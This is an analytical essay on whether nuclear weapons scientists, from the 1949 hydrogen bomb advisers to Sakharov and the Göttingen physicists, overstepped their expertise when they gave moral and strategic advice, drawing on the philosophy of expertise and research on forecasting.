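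Strauss thought the opposite. If the United States had begun only after a successful Soviet test, he later wrote, there was "no reason to believe that we would have been accorded time" to catch up. Two Washington reporters made a milder charge in a 1954 book on the bomb's history. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* summarised their claim that opposition to the weapon had delayed it and that the country had narrowly missed losing its superiority. Both Strauss's claim and the reporters' are more plausible if the Soviets were less than a year behind, as people long thought because they counted from the American Mike test to the Soviet Layer Cake. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) pointed out that the Layer Cake was a large boosted fission bomb, and that the gap between comparable tests was three years.

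In his June 1954 opinion, Commissioner Murray concluded that events had proved the advice wrong. That was reasonable given what he knew, because the mistaken comparison was then the only one available to most people. The November 1955 test and the evidence about the Layer Cake have since weakened his conclusion.

Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called Strauss's fears "almost surely nonsense". But he found York "persuasive technically, but not politically", because any president who had renounced the weapon alone and then seen an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. He thought Truman was right, given the choice as his officials presented it. York and Bundy can both be correct, because York was assessing military danger and Bundy was assessing what a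 president could survive politically.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Of the advisers' strategic judgments, the majority's hope that American restraint would set an example has held up worst. Dean Acheson could not understand why Oppenheimer and Conant thought it might lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy, who knew and admired Oppenheimer, found that neither adviser ever gave a solid reason. The majority also expected the Soviet government to ignore an American bomb, so a reader could fairly ask why it would respond to the lack of one.

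The best-known testimony comes from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. In his 1990 memoirs, he recalled that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Eisenhower and Sagdeev (1990), two of his friends, noted in their review *Sakharov in His Own Words* that Sakharov felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in the American dispute, which embarrassed many of his admirers.

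Sakharov's account is credible because by the 1980s he had good reason to think badly of the bomb and of the state he built it for. But in 1950 he was a young physicist who knew Stalin's thinking only indirectly, so his account is an informed inference about a choice Stalin never faced.

Soviet records support the same conclusion. Yakov Zel'dovich had led a team working on the hydrogen bomb since 1946, and Igor Tamm's group, which included Sakharov, had joined in 1948. In July 1950 the Soviet weapons laboratory considered a very large fission bomb, much like the American King. Goncharov reports that its scientific council thought the bomb competitive with the Layer Cake but refused to treat it as a replacement, partly because a hydrogen bomb would show that its makers could release almost unlimited energy. The laboratory therefore rejected nearly the same alternative that York and the committee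 had thought reasonable, which was to stop at fission bombs.

There is one piece of evidence for American influence on the Soviet decision. The committee that ran the Soviet atomic project discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's announcement, and the government issued its main order on 26 February. Truman's decision probably affected the urgency of the Soviet programme but not its existence.

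This doesn't apply directly to Fermi and Rabi, who relied on a pledge rather than an example. Bundy thought one discussion could have turned their idea into what we would now call a thermonuclear test ban, an agreement that neither side would explode such a device in the atmosphere. The Americans could have policed it from outside the Soviet Union, by the same means that had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests worked on the same principle. Bundy complained that nobody studied the idea, asked Fermi and Rabi to explain it or put it to Truman, though he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

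The proposal combined physics with diplomacy, and Bundy, who was not a physicist, thought it was the best idea anybody had that autumn. A strict division between technical and political advice would have made it harder to think of, because a diplomat would not have known how reliably a test could be detected, and proposing a treaty would have been outside a physicist's role.

### Whose question was it?

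The critics thought the advisers were doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) defines trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgment on questions in another where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later made claims about vitamin C and disease that medical researchers rejected. Ballantyne thinks trespassers tend to be overconfident, because judging a question well takes both evidence and skill, and people without the skill may be unable to notice that they lack it. He does not rule out ever judging questions outside one's field, but he thinks people who recognise the danger will be much more modest.

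The description fits part of the 1949 report well. When the six members of the majority wrote about world opinion or the effect of an example on Moscow, they gave no evidence, and a specialist would have asked for some. It fits other parts badly, because they address what Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, which need evidence and skills from more than one field. Two examples are whether a treaty without inspectors would be safe and whether a Super had suitable targets. Everyone who answers a hybrid question trespasses to some degree. The question about targets, for instance, needed both the physicists, who knew what the weapon would destroy, and General Bradley, who knew what he wanted to destroy. The remedy for this kind of trespassing is to bring the fields together, as Carroll Wilson's proposed panel would have done.

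Mikkel Gerken argues in *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that scientists who speak outside their expertise should, in some contexts, say so, because listeners may otherwise treat their words as expert testimony. Henry Smyth did this when he admitted that he lacked special competence. The committee's members did so only in part, by calling their recommendations opinions. They did not write that they had no special knowledge of Soviet politics, but the commissioners knew their careers and can hardly have thought they had any.

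If physicists lacked the expertise to call the Super morally wrong, it is not obvious who had it. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought it was not a moral philosopher's job to tell people what they ought to do. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that philosophers are trained to argue, understand moral concepts and can think about moral problems full time, so it would be surprising if they were no better at it than other people. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath pointed out that moral experts are hard to identify, because we have no independent way to check their judgments as we can check a forecast against the weather.

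Psychologists can at least test whether philosophers' judgments are consistent. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same moral puzzles in different orders. In some puzzles, a person can save five people by causing the death of one, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing someone in front of it. The order should make no difference to what is right, but it changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect.

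In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case before answering, but this did not help. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion on it were affected as much as the rest.

These results come from short hypothetical puzzles. They show that philosophers are unsteady in one respect, but not that philosophers lack moral insight or that physicists are any better. They do make it harder to argue that the moral question of 1949 belonged to a profession that would have answered it more reliably. The advisers also faced an argument that resembled these puzzles. When Senator McMahon compared one Super with 143 fission bombs, he described the same destruction in another way and expected a different reaction.

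### Did the officials do better?

On strategy, the other possible judges were easier to name. If the committee had kept to physics, generals, diplomats and elected officials would have judged the Super's military and political value without its advice. The committee's record should therefore be compared with theirs rather than with perfect foresight.

The best general evidence on political experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a study that began in the 1980s and ran for about two decades. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected more than 80,000 forecasts. A typical question asked for the probabilities of three outcomes, such as something staying the same, increasing or decreasing. Tetlock checked whether events happened as often as the experts' probabilities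 implied, and whether the experts gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that did not.

Tetlock's experts did little better than someone who gave all three futures equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. When he asked them about parts of the world outside their specialities, they did about as well as the specialists. Students who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than both groups. General knowledge of current affairs seemed to help up to a point, after which specialised knowledge added very little.

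Tetlock's finding weakens the case for leaving strategy to strategists. If a specialist on the Soviet Union could barely beat an informed outsider, the committee's answer to Pike's question may not have been much less accurate than a specialist's. But the outsiders in his study were mostly social scientists and other professional commentators, not physicists. His result also suggests that nobody's forecast of Soviet behaviour deserved much confidence, including the committee's.

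Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts depended more on their style of thinking than on their speciality. He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them, and found that the foxes forecast better. By that standard Smyth's contribution to the commissioners' memorandum looks good, because he doubted "the ability of even the wisest to predict future events" and therefore recommended an early review of the decision. The majority's statement that a Super "should never be produced" looks worse, as does Strauss's certainty about atheists. Tetlock also found that experts tend to accept claims about how history might have gone when those claims suit their politics, which is a reason to be a little wary of both York's and Strauss's alternative worlds.

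The officials of 1949 had a mixed record. The Soviet atomic bomb surprised most of them, though it arrived about when scientists in 1945 had expected. According to Bethe, the military showed little interest in small-diameter fission weapons when the committee and Los Alamos promoted them, but by 1954 it was "clamoring for more". The Pentagon had misjudged the military worth of these weapons, a question it thought it alone should answer.

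The Joint Chiefs did better on other points. They held that an American decision to refrain would not stop anyone else from developing the weapon, which agrees with almost everything we have learned since. They expected the Super to use ore and industrial plant more efficiently than fission bombs, and it eventually did, though they had no better idea than the committee of how anyone would build it. In *The United States Military Position*, they also insisted on "an imperative necessity of determining the feasibility" of a thermonuclear explosion. Finding out whether the weapon could work before deciding whether to have it was arguably better advice than refusing to find out, provided that the country could still stop afterwards, but Acheson recognised that it probably couldn't.

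The main claim of the weapon's supporters, that a Soviet monopoly of it would be "intolerable", is as untested as the committee's claim that atomic bombs would be enough. Bundy wrote that Acheson could see that the Pentagon's case for the weapons was weak. The AEC's representatives had asked what the military would use them for and got only slow answers.

The physicists who supported the Super did no better than those who opposed it. Lawrence and Alvarez feared that the Soviets might already be ahead, but the Soviets had not yet ordered a full programme. Strauss's estimate that development would take two years was also too short. Harold Urey, a chemist, came closer with a more cautious argument. He was "very unhappy to conclude" that the country should build the weapon, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), but he thought that intentionally losing an arms race would mean losing its liberties.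 A rule that kept Fermi from advising on strategy would also have excluded Urey.

The people who made the decision often knew less than the advisers they might have excluded. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning, could not have judged whether his country had enough fission bombs, because he did not know how many it had or how powerful they were, as the advisory committee's members did. Truman had found the Joint Chiefs' paper persuasive by 19 January, and he approved his special committee's recommendation in a seven-minute meeting without reading the analysis behind it. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and everyone correctly agreed that they could. But nobody in the room told him that the two countries might agree not to test one, because the idea had come from two physicists who had gone beyond their subject.

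## What happened when other weapons scientists held back or spoke out?

In June 1945, four years before the debate over the Super, Oppenheimer and Fermi helped advise the government on using the atomic bomb against Japan. They saw no acceptable alternative to using it, and no official complained that they had strayed from physics. The contrast with the criticism Oppenheimer later faced proves little by itself, but scientists in several countries have also given their governments moral or strategic opinions about weapons. How officials treated them can help show whether Oppenheimer's critics were applying a rule about experts or objecting to advice they disliked.

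### Two reports in one week

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee in May 1945. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), its official function was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity". *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the wartime programme, describes a broader task that included recommending how to use atomic weapons during the war. The physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up the committee's Scientific Panel.

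In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) responded to a request to comment on the first use of the bomb. They recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might soon be ready, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. They reported that their scientific colleagues disagreed about whether to demonstrate the bomb or attack with it, and sided with those who favored attack, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They then disclaimed any "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power had created.

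The panel's disclaimer was honest, but its members still made a recommendation that depended on the competence they said they lacked. They wrote that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Physicists could say what an explosion over an empty island would look like, but not how the Japanese government would respond to it. Under the middle version of the rule, which bars recommendations, the panel should have described the explosion and stopped there.

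On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It adopted less of the advice about telling other countries. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it concluded that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allied leaders in Germany in July.

Five days before the panel's memo, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued against a surprise attack in *The Franck Report*. Their group, chaired by the Nobel laureate physicist James Franck, worked at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory and included Glenn Seaborg, who later joined the General Advisory Committee. Unlike the panel, they volunteered their opinion, but they too said that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They justified speaking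 on the grounds that they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. The same defence from secrecy applies to the advisers of 1949, but it was stronger in June 1945, when almost nobody outside the project could have raised the question.

They argued that a surprise attack was a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control the bomb:

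- If agreement was possible, a surprise attack might destroy the trust it required. America should show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and use it on Japan only if they and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.
- If agreement was impossible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw the bomb. America was five or six years from a substantial stockpile, so it should delay the start and leave its rivals guessing whether the weapon worked.

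The panel rejected a demonstration because it did not expect one to end the war, but the Chicago group mainly wanted a demonstration to make a later agreement possible. The panel knew this, since it mentioned colleagues who feared that using the bomb would weaken America's position in negotiations. It thought military use would improve international prospects but gave little argument for this.

The Chicago group's forecasts were uneven, and the one closest to physics was the most accurate. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb after four. They doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, but Japan surrendered within a week of the second, although historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. They also suspected that Americans would disapprove of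 using such a weapon first, as they disapproved of poison gas, but a Gallup poll that August found about 85 per cent in favour of the bombing.

Officials edited the Chicago scientists' report before it was published in 1946, though they did not tell the scientists that they had overstepped. The scientists had written that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A censor changed this to "considerations, merely, of military tactics", which removed the suggestion that the wrong people might be deciding. He also blotted out one sentence.

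Two months later, officials were less receptive to the Scientific Panel's advice. The Interim Committee had asked the panel about future technical work, and in their reply of 17 August, *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) also gave their opinions on national security. They doubted that weapons alone could make the country safe and wanted the government to try to make future wars impossible. James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, sent word to Oppenheimer that an international agreement was not practical for the time being, and that he and "the rest of the gang" should carry on with their work at full force. Officials had taken most of the political advice the same four men gave in June, which, unlike the August letter, supported the government's plans.

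### Blackett, the "layman"

The physicist Patrick Blackett had fought at Jutland as a naval officer and, during the Second World War, directed operational research at the Admiralty, using statistics to improve tactics against submarines. In 1945 Clement Attlee's new Labour government put him on its Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, whose remit included military uses. That November Blackett argued in a memorandum that Britain should not build its own atomic bomb, because having one would make the country less secure. Attlee noted that Blackett, "a distinguished scientist", was speaking on political and military problems "on which he is a layman".

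Attlee was wrong about the military half of that and closer to right about politics, but expertise was scarce there too. *The Nuclear Certificate*, an introduction to a collection of British cabinet papers on the bomb, quotes Attlee's later admission that he knew "absolutely nothing" about the consequences when Truman decided to attack Japan, except that this bomb was bigger than an ordinary one. A rule that kept laymen from giving opinions would have silenced most of the people in office too, as it would have in 1949.

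The ministers' own reasons were not especially technical or military. At a meeting in October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, said that Britain needed a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". In January 1947 ministers decided to build one, and they hid the £100 million budget so well that Winston Churchill was amazed to discover it when he returned to office in 1951. *The Nuclear Certificate* calls the British bomb at least as much a political weapon as a military one. If so, Blackett and the ministers were arguing about prestige and alliances, subjects on which no profession has special authority.

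Attlee did not punish Blackett or refuse to see him. The catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *Correspondence with Clement Attlee* mentions a "friendly interview" in late 1946 about a memorandum on international control, and arrangements for another on 15 February 1947. On 17 February Blackett urged Attlee to reconstitute the advisory committee and make Henry Tizard, a senior defence scientist, its deputy chairman. But ministers had made the main decision a month earlier. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

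### Eighteen physicists and a chancellor

The eighteen West German scientists who issued the Göttingen declaration in April 1957 included Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born. Several of them advised the government on reactors and nuclear research. Nobody had asked them about arming the Bundeswehr, the new West German army, with nuclear weapons, but they heard about it from Franz Josef Strauss, the minister for atomic affairs, who talked over wine after meetings. Strauss became defence minister in October 1956, and in November the physicists wrote to him, warning that they could not stay silent if the government intended to acquire the weapons. When he met them in January, he berated them and threatened to use the law on treason. He then told them the government did not want a national nuclear force but thought NATO's European members needed nuclear weapons.

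The physicists disagreed about what to do next. Hans Kopfermann, Otto Haxel, Heinz Maier-Leibnitz and Wolfgang Gentner thought the letter was enough, because they did not want to interfere in political problems whose implications they could not judge. They were holding themselves to something like the strong version of the rule. Three of them changed their minds after Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told reporters on 5 April that tactical nuclear weapons were only a further development of artillery, but Gentner did not sign.

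The signatories began with the facts that a single tactical weapon had much the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb, that one hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable for a time, and that nobody knew how to protect a large population. They then turned to politics, though they expected people to deny their right to do so. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace for now, and did not claim to be competent to advise the great powers. But they thought a small country like theirs would protect itself best by renouncing nuclear weapons. They declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons. The University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives a loose English version.

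This final pledge is different from anything in the 1949 report. Whether West Germany would be safer without the weapons is a strategic question, but Heisenberg needed no expertise in strategy to decide that he would not help build them. A critic who wants scientists to leave policy to governments can still accept their right to refuse the work.

Adenauer replied within hours. He said that the advice to renounce nuclear weapons had nothing to do with scientific knowledge and was purely a matter of foreign and military policy. He was right about that advice, but he said less about the facts, even though his own factual remark about artillery had provoked the declaration. The scientists had gone to his minister twice, but according to The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), he told his party that they were meddling in things they did not understand and should have come to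 him first.

*Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011) portrays the physicists as less innocent than most anniversary tributes do. Adenauer's distinction between tactical and strategic weapons was standard military language, and Heisenberg had himself used equally soothing language when he called the civil nuclear industry simply a further development of the chemical industry. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the main author of the declaration, had wanted a public statement for months and later recalled smiling when Adenauer gave him the occasion. This suggests that the physicists chose to engage in politics rather than being forced into it, though it doesn't make the facts in the declaration false.

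With an election five months away, the government changed its approach when even conservative newspapers praised the scientists. On 17 April Adenauer spoke to five of the signatories for three-quarters of an hour and had two generals explain the military balance. His spokesman then produced a joint statement he had drafted beforehand. Lorenz thinks the meeting was a trap. The final text affirmed that both sides wanted general disarmament and that West Germany would not make its own nuclear weapons, but it left out the argument that renouncing nuclear weapons was the best protection.

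In early May the government secretly accepted an American proposal to equip NATO armies with nuclear delivery systems, with the warheads under American control. Adenauer won the election in September with just over half the vote. The signatories were nevertheless satisfied, because the government had publicly promised not to make the bomb, and Germany never has. But it had already given up making nuclear weapons on its own territory in the treaties of 1954, so the declaration probably did more to strengthen a commitment than to create one.

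### "Leave politics to us"

In 1958 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov published an estimate of the harm done by radioactivity from atmospheric nuclear tests. The figure, which sakharov.space gives as 10,000 deaths per megaton, assumes that even very small doses of radiation do some harm, which scientists still debate. Sakharov went on to ask what "moral and political conclusions" people should draw from the numbers. According to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he saw the paper as the start of his social awareness.

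The Nation's *A Bombmaker of Conscience* recounts that at a banquet after a successful test, Sakharov proposed a toast that the bombs should explode "always over test sites and never over cities". Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin had already answered him then with a crude joke. In Sakharov's telling, an old man prays to be hardened and guided, and his wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding herself. Nedelin meant that scientists should supply the weapon and leave decisions about its use to others, the same view expressed in the phrase "on tap, not on top".

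In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev summoned the weapons scientists to the Kremlin to tell them that the Soviet Union would resume testing after a pause of almost three years. He had already made the decision and was not asking for advice. Sakharov alone objected openly, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Only the technical argument was within his speciality. Khrushchev told the gathering that he would be "a jellyfish" and not the head of the government if he "listened to people like Sakharov". Sakharov recalled Khrushchev complaining that Sakharov had moved from science into politics, and saying that politics should be left to the specialists, meaning the party leaders.

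The tests went ahead. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful in history, which Sakharov had helped design. He estimated that a test of that size would eventually kill half a million people. Khrushchev did not punish him for objecting. In 1962, according to the London Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, he seated Sakharov beside him at a Kremlin banquet and thanked him for his work. That September Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev and asked him to stop a test that Sakharov thought pointless. Time's *The Dissident ANDREI SAKHAROV* reports that Khrushchev promised to look into postponing it, but the explosion took place the next day, and Sakharov wept.

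Sakharov lost his weapons work in 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom reached the West. The Soviet government could tolerate his objections while he raised them in private and kept making bombs. Gray and Morgan had expected more from Oppenheimer when they faulted his lack of enthusiasm, though he faced a security hearing rather than the exile the Soviet government later imposed on Sakharov.

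### The President's own committee

In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members advised on weapons and many other subjects, normally in confidence. When Richard Nixon was president, some current and former members publicly opposed him on two projects.

Safeguard was a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to protect American missile silos. Its opponents told Congress in 1969 that an enemy could overwhelm it with extra warheads or blind its radars, and that building it would encourage the Soviet Union to add missiles. Their argument was partly technical and partly strategic, and the dispute led to a professional inquiry into some of the witnesses. The Senate let Safeguard go ahead by the narrowest of margins, but the army completed only one site, in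 North Dakota, and closed it within months of opening it in 1975.

The other was the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that the government was helping Boeing develop. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, led a panel that advised the White House in 1969 to stop paying for it. The administration did not release the report and kept asking Congress for money. Garwin then testified against the aircraft, using public information. Congress ended the funding in March 1971.

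The White House had asked Garwin to study the aircraft, so it had little reason to question his expertise. It objected that a president's adviser had fought the president in Congress. That objection applies even to purely technical testimony, because an adviser can break a confidence while discussing only engine noise. It is also fairer than Attlee's complaint, since presidents will hear less frank advice if they expect it to be repeated in a congressional hearing. But Congress was being asked to pay for the aircraft without seeing the advice against it. Garwin helped Congress by relying on what was already public, which seems a reasonable compromise.

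In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the committee and his science adviser's office and passing their duties to the director of the National Science Foundation. He presented this as part of a plan to shrink the White House staff, and he cut other offices too. Many scientists thought he was punishing dissent. The two explanations could both be true, and his irritation probably made the committee an easier target. In 1976 Congress passed a law restoring a White House science office.

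### Who gets told to stick to physics?

The table compares the cases, with separate rows for the two groups of 1945.

| Scientists | What officials had asked | What they said beyond physics | Official reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel, June 1945 | How to use the bomb first | Use it, but tell other powers beforehand | Agreed to use it, and to only a vague hint | The attacks of August 1945 |
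| Franck's group, 1945 | Nothing | No surprise attack; seek international control | No rebuke; later censorship | The attacks went ahead without specific warning |
| Blackett, 1945 | Advice on atomic energy, including military uses | A British bomb would reduce security | A layman in politics and war | Britain decided on a bomb in 1947 |
| Göttingen physicists, 1957 | Advice on reactors and research | West Germany should renounce nuclear weapons | Ignorant of politics, then invited to lunch | No German bomb, but American warheads for German forces |
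| Sakharov, 1961 | Nothing; they announced a decision | Tests would damage international security | Should leave politics to politicians | A test of about 50 megatons |
| Nixon's science advisers, 1969–73 | Confidential technical advice | Safeguard would feed the arms race | Disloyal | Nixon abolished the committee |

Officials told three of the five objecting groups that they had gone beyond their subject. They made a different complaint about Nixon's advisers and mostly ignored Franck's group. In June 1945 they made no such complaint to the one group that favoured using a weapon. This fits the suspicion that advisers are accused of going beyond their subject when they object. But these cases are a poor sample, because historians remember them for the quarrels they caused. An adviser who urged a weapon and overstepped without causing a quarrel would be easy to miss, so the suspicion needs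 testing on advisers who favoured weapons.

Physicists in Britain had given moral and strategic judgments from the start. In 1940 two refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum that helped to start the British project. They explained how a bomb could work, but also wrote that the threat of retaliation was the best defence against one, and that the number of civilians it would kill might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. The government read these judgments as part of a useful paper. In February 1945 Edward Appleton, who ran the government's scientific research department, told the King's private secretary that there was no doubt "a couple of them would end the war overnight". He was predicting how the Japanese government would behave, with far more confidence than the Chicago group ever showed.

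West Germany offers a closer comparison, because its government faced physicists on both sides at once. Adenauer's party recruited Pascual Jordan, a founder of quantum mechanics, to answer the Göttingen declaration. In a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000, he wrote that physicists were on average less competent to judge security policy than a citizen who read the newspapers. Elsewhere he called the declaration an invitation to collective suicide, itself a sweeping judgment on security policy. Lorenz reports that the party placed him well on its list of candidates, and that he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. Adenauer had wanted to recruit von Weizsäcker instead, so he plainly did not object to physicists in politics.

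Advisers who advocate weapons are also criticised, but usually on different grounds. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, promoted the bombing of German working-class housing. Blackett and Tizard told the government that he had greatly overestimated the damage it would do. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow later cited Cherwell as a warning against giving one scientist so much power. In the 1980s Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons work at the Livermore laboratory, objected that Edward Teller's letters to officials had oversold an X-ray laser for missile defence. Woodruff eventually gave up his post. These critics, most of them scientists themselves, said that the two men were wrong or had too much influence. They rarely suggested that the men should have kept their strategic opinions to themselves.

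At least one president objected to the influence of scientists who wanted to build more weapons. In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, who had worked for him, later asked whether he had anyone in particular in mind, and recalled that Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Both had pressed for more than he wanted to build, and in 1957 Teller had gone to the White House to argue against a ban on nuclear tests. Eisenhower's complaint suggests that officials criticize whichever scientists press them to do what they do not want to do. Those scientists have usually been the ones who objected to a weapon, because governments have usually wanted to build it.

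## How can advisers state moral objections without misusing their authority?

An adviser who accepts the President's right to decide can still mislead him. When Fermi told officials how a weapon would work, they had to rely on him because they could not check the physics. If he then told them that building it was wrong, they might have treated his moral opinion like a scientific finding out of habit, although he knew no more about right and wrong than they did.

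The opposite danger is that people who dislike a scientist's moral or political views stop believing the science. The Knight Foundation's *“Defactionalizing” Science* attributes part of the hostility to experts to scientists who act as philosopher kings and answer "normative questions about which science is silent". A good way of stating moral objections would avoid both dangers, but researchers have mostly tested for this loss of trust.

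### Saying where the expertise stops

Mikkel Gerken advises scientists to say when they are speaking outside their field, which guards against undeserved trust. He doesn't ask them to keep quiet, and they don't need a disclaimer where nobody could be confused. Hartley Rowe, for example, didn't need one when he said that he didn't like to see women and children killed, because nobody could have taken that for an engineering opinion.

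*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses have to stay inside their field, and that telling the court they are not speaking as experts does not excuse them for leaving it. A stricter rule makes sense for witnesses than for government advisers, because lawyers can call another witness for any question the first can't answer. A government running a secret weapons programme may have nobody else to ask, so it would lose more if its adviser stayed silent.

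Disclaimers are also less useful than they seem. In the same memo, the Scientific Panel of 1945 disclaimed special competence in political and military problems and recommended using the bomb on Japan. Readers could not tell from the disclaimer which sentences to discount. The committee of 1949 did a little better by putting its recommendations on the Super in signed annexes, although it left some moral judgments in the main report.

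Advisers help the reader more by setting out their moral argument in steps than by stating only their conclusion. Fermi and Rabi argued that the Super would destroy an area larger than any military target, so using it would kill civilians, which was wrong. An official had to trust physicists about the area, but he could ask a general about the targets and judge for himself whether killing civilians was wrong. If Fermi and Rabi had written only that the weapon was evil, he could have accepted or rejected their judgment but could not have examined their reasons.

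### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, proposed the best-known scheme for sorting advisers in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He describes four roles:

- The pure scientist does research and leaves others to find a use for it.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask but, as naturalsciences.ch explains, leaves the preferences to them.
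- The issue advocate argues for one option and so tries to narrow the choice.
- The honest broker tries, in Pielke's words as The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* quotes them, "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice".

The roles come from combining two views of democracy with two views of science. According to American Scientist, Pielke names the views of democracy after James Madison, who saw politics as a contest between interest groups, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who saw democracy as a system in which experts set out the options and the public or its representatives choose.

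| | Experts compete like any other interest group | Experts clarify the options for others |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts right leads to good policy | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| Facts matter only through their use in politics | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

The suitable role depends on the problem. Pielke contrasts a room of people who learn that a tornado is coming with a room of people arguing about abortion. Everyone in the first room wants to survive, so a good forecast nearly settles what to do. More facts will not settle the abortion argument, because people want different things. In that case, he thinks a scientist should choose openly between advocacy and honest brokering. The decision on the Super was much closer to the abortion argument, since Strauss and the committee's majority agreed on the odds but disagreed about almost everything else.

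Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but he condemns "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim to be reporting facts while using their standing to push a policy. Oppenheimer would have been guilty of this if he had understated the odds of success because he disliked the weapon. A signed annex recommending that the country renounce the Super is open advocacy. When Bethe spoke to the committee only about feasibility, he was acting as a science arbiter, although his opinion of the weapon would have interested its members.

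Fermi and Rabi acted as both advocates and honest brokers. As advocates, they narrowed the choice by calling the hydrogen bomb evil, but they also widened it, as honest brokers do, by proposing a pledge that other countries could police from a distance. An official who wanted only honest brokers would have missed that proposal, because their moral objection led them to look for an alternative.

Honest brokering is also hard. In *SERIES*, his restatement of the scheme, Pielke admits that it is "really difficult" for one individual to be an arbiter or an honest broker, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. The New Atlantis describes the broker as having no stake in the outcome, but physicists who might have to build the weapon do have a stake, as does everyone who might be attacked with it.

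According to American Scientist, Schattschneider's view might better be called "guided democracy", because experts draw up the list of options and the official can choose only from that list. Truman, for example, had no chance to accept or reject a thermonuclear test ban because he never heard of the idea.

4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the role of thoughtful partisan, which it takes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. A thoughtful partisan accepts that every analysis serves some interests and values and not others, but tries to help people solve a shared problem instead of trying to win. That is a fair description of Rabi. But a thoughtful partisan doesn't help the reader of a secret report much if everyone who understands the facts is on the same side.

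### Does speaking out cost scientists trust?

If moral advice made people doubt technical advice, a government would have a practical reason to discourage it. Surveys suggest that most people do not mind scientists taking part in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. Twenty-three per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 19 per cent disagreed that they should communicate their findings to politicians. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale, so some of those who did not disagree were neutral rather than supportive.

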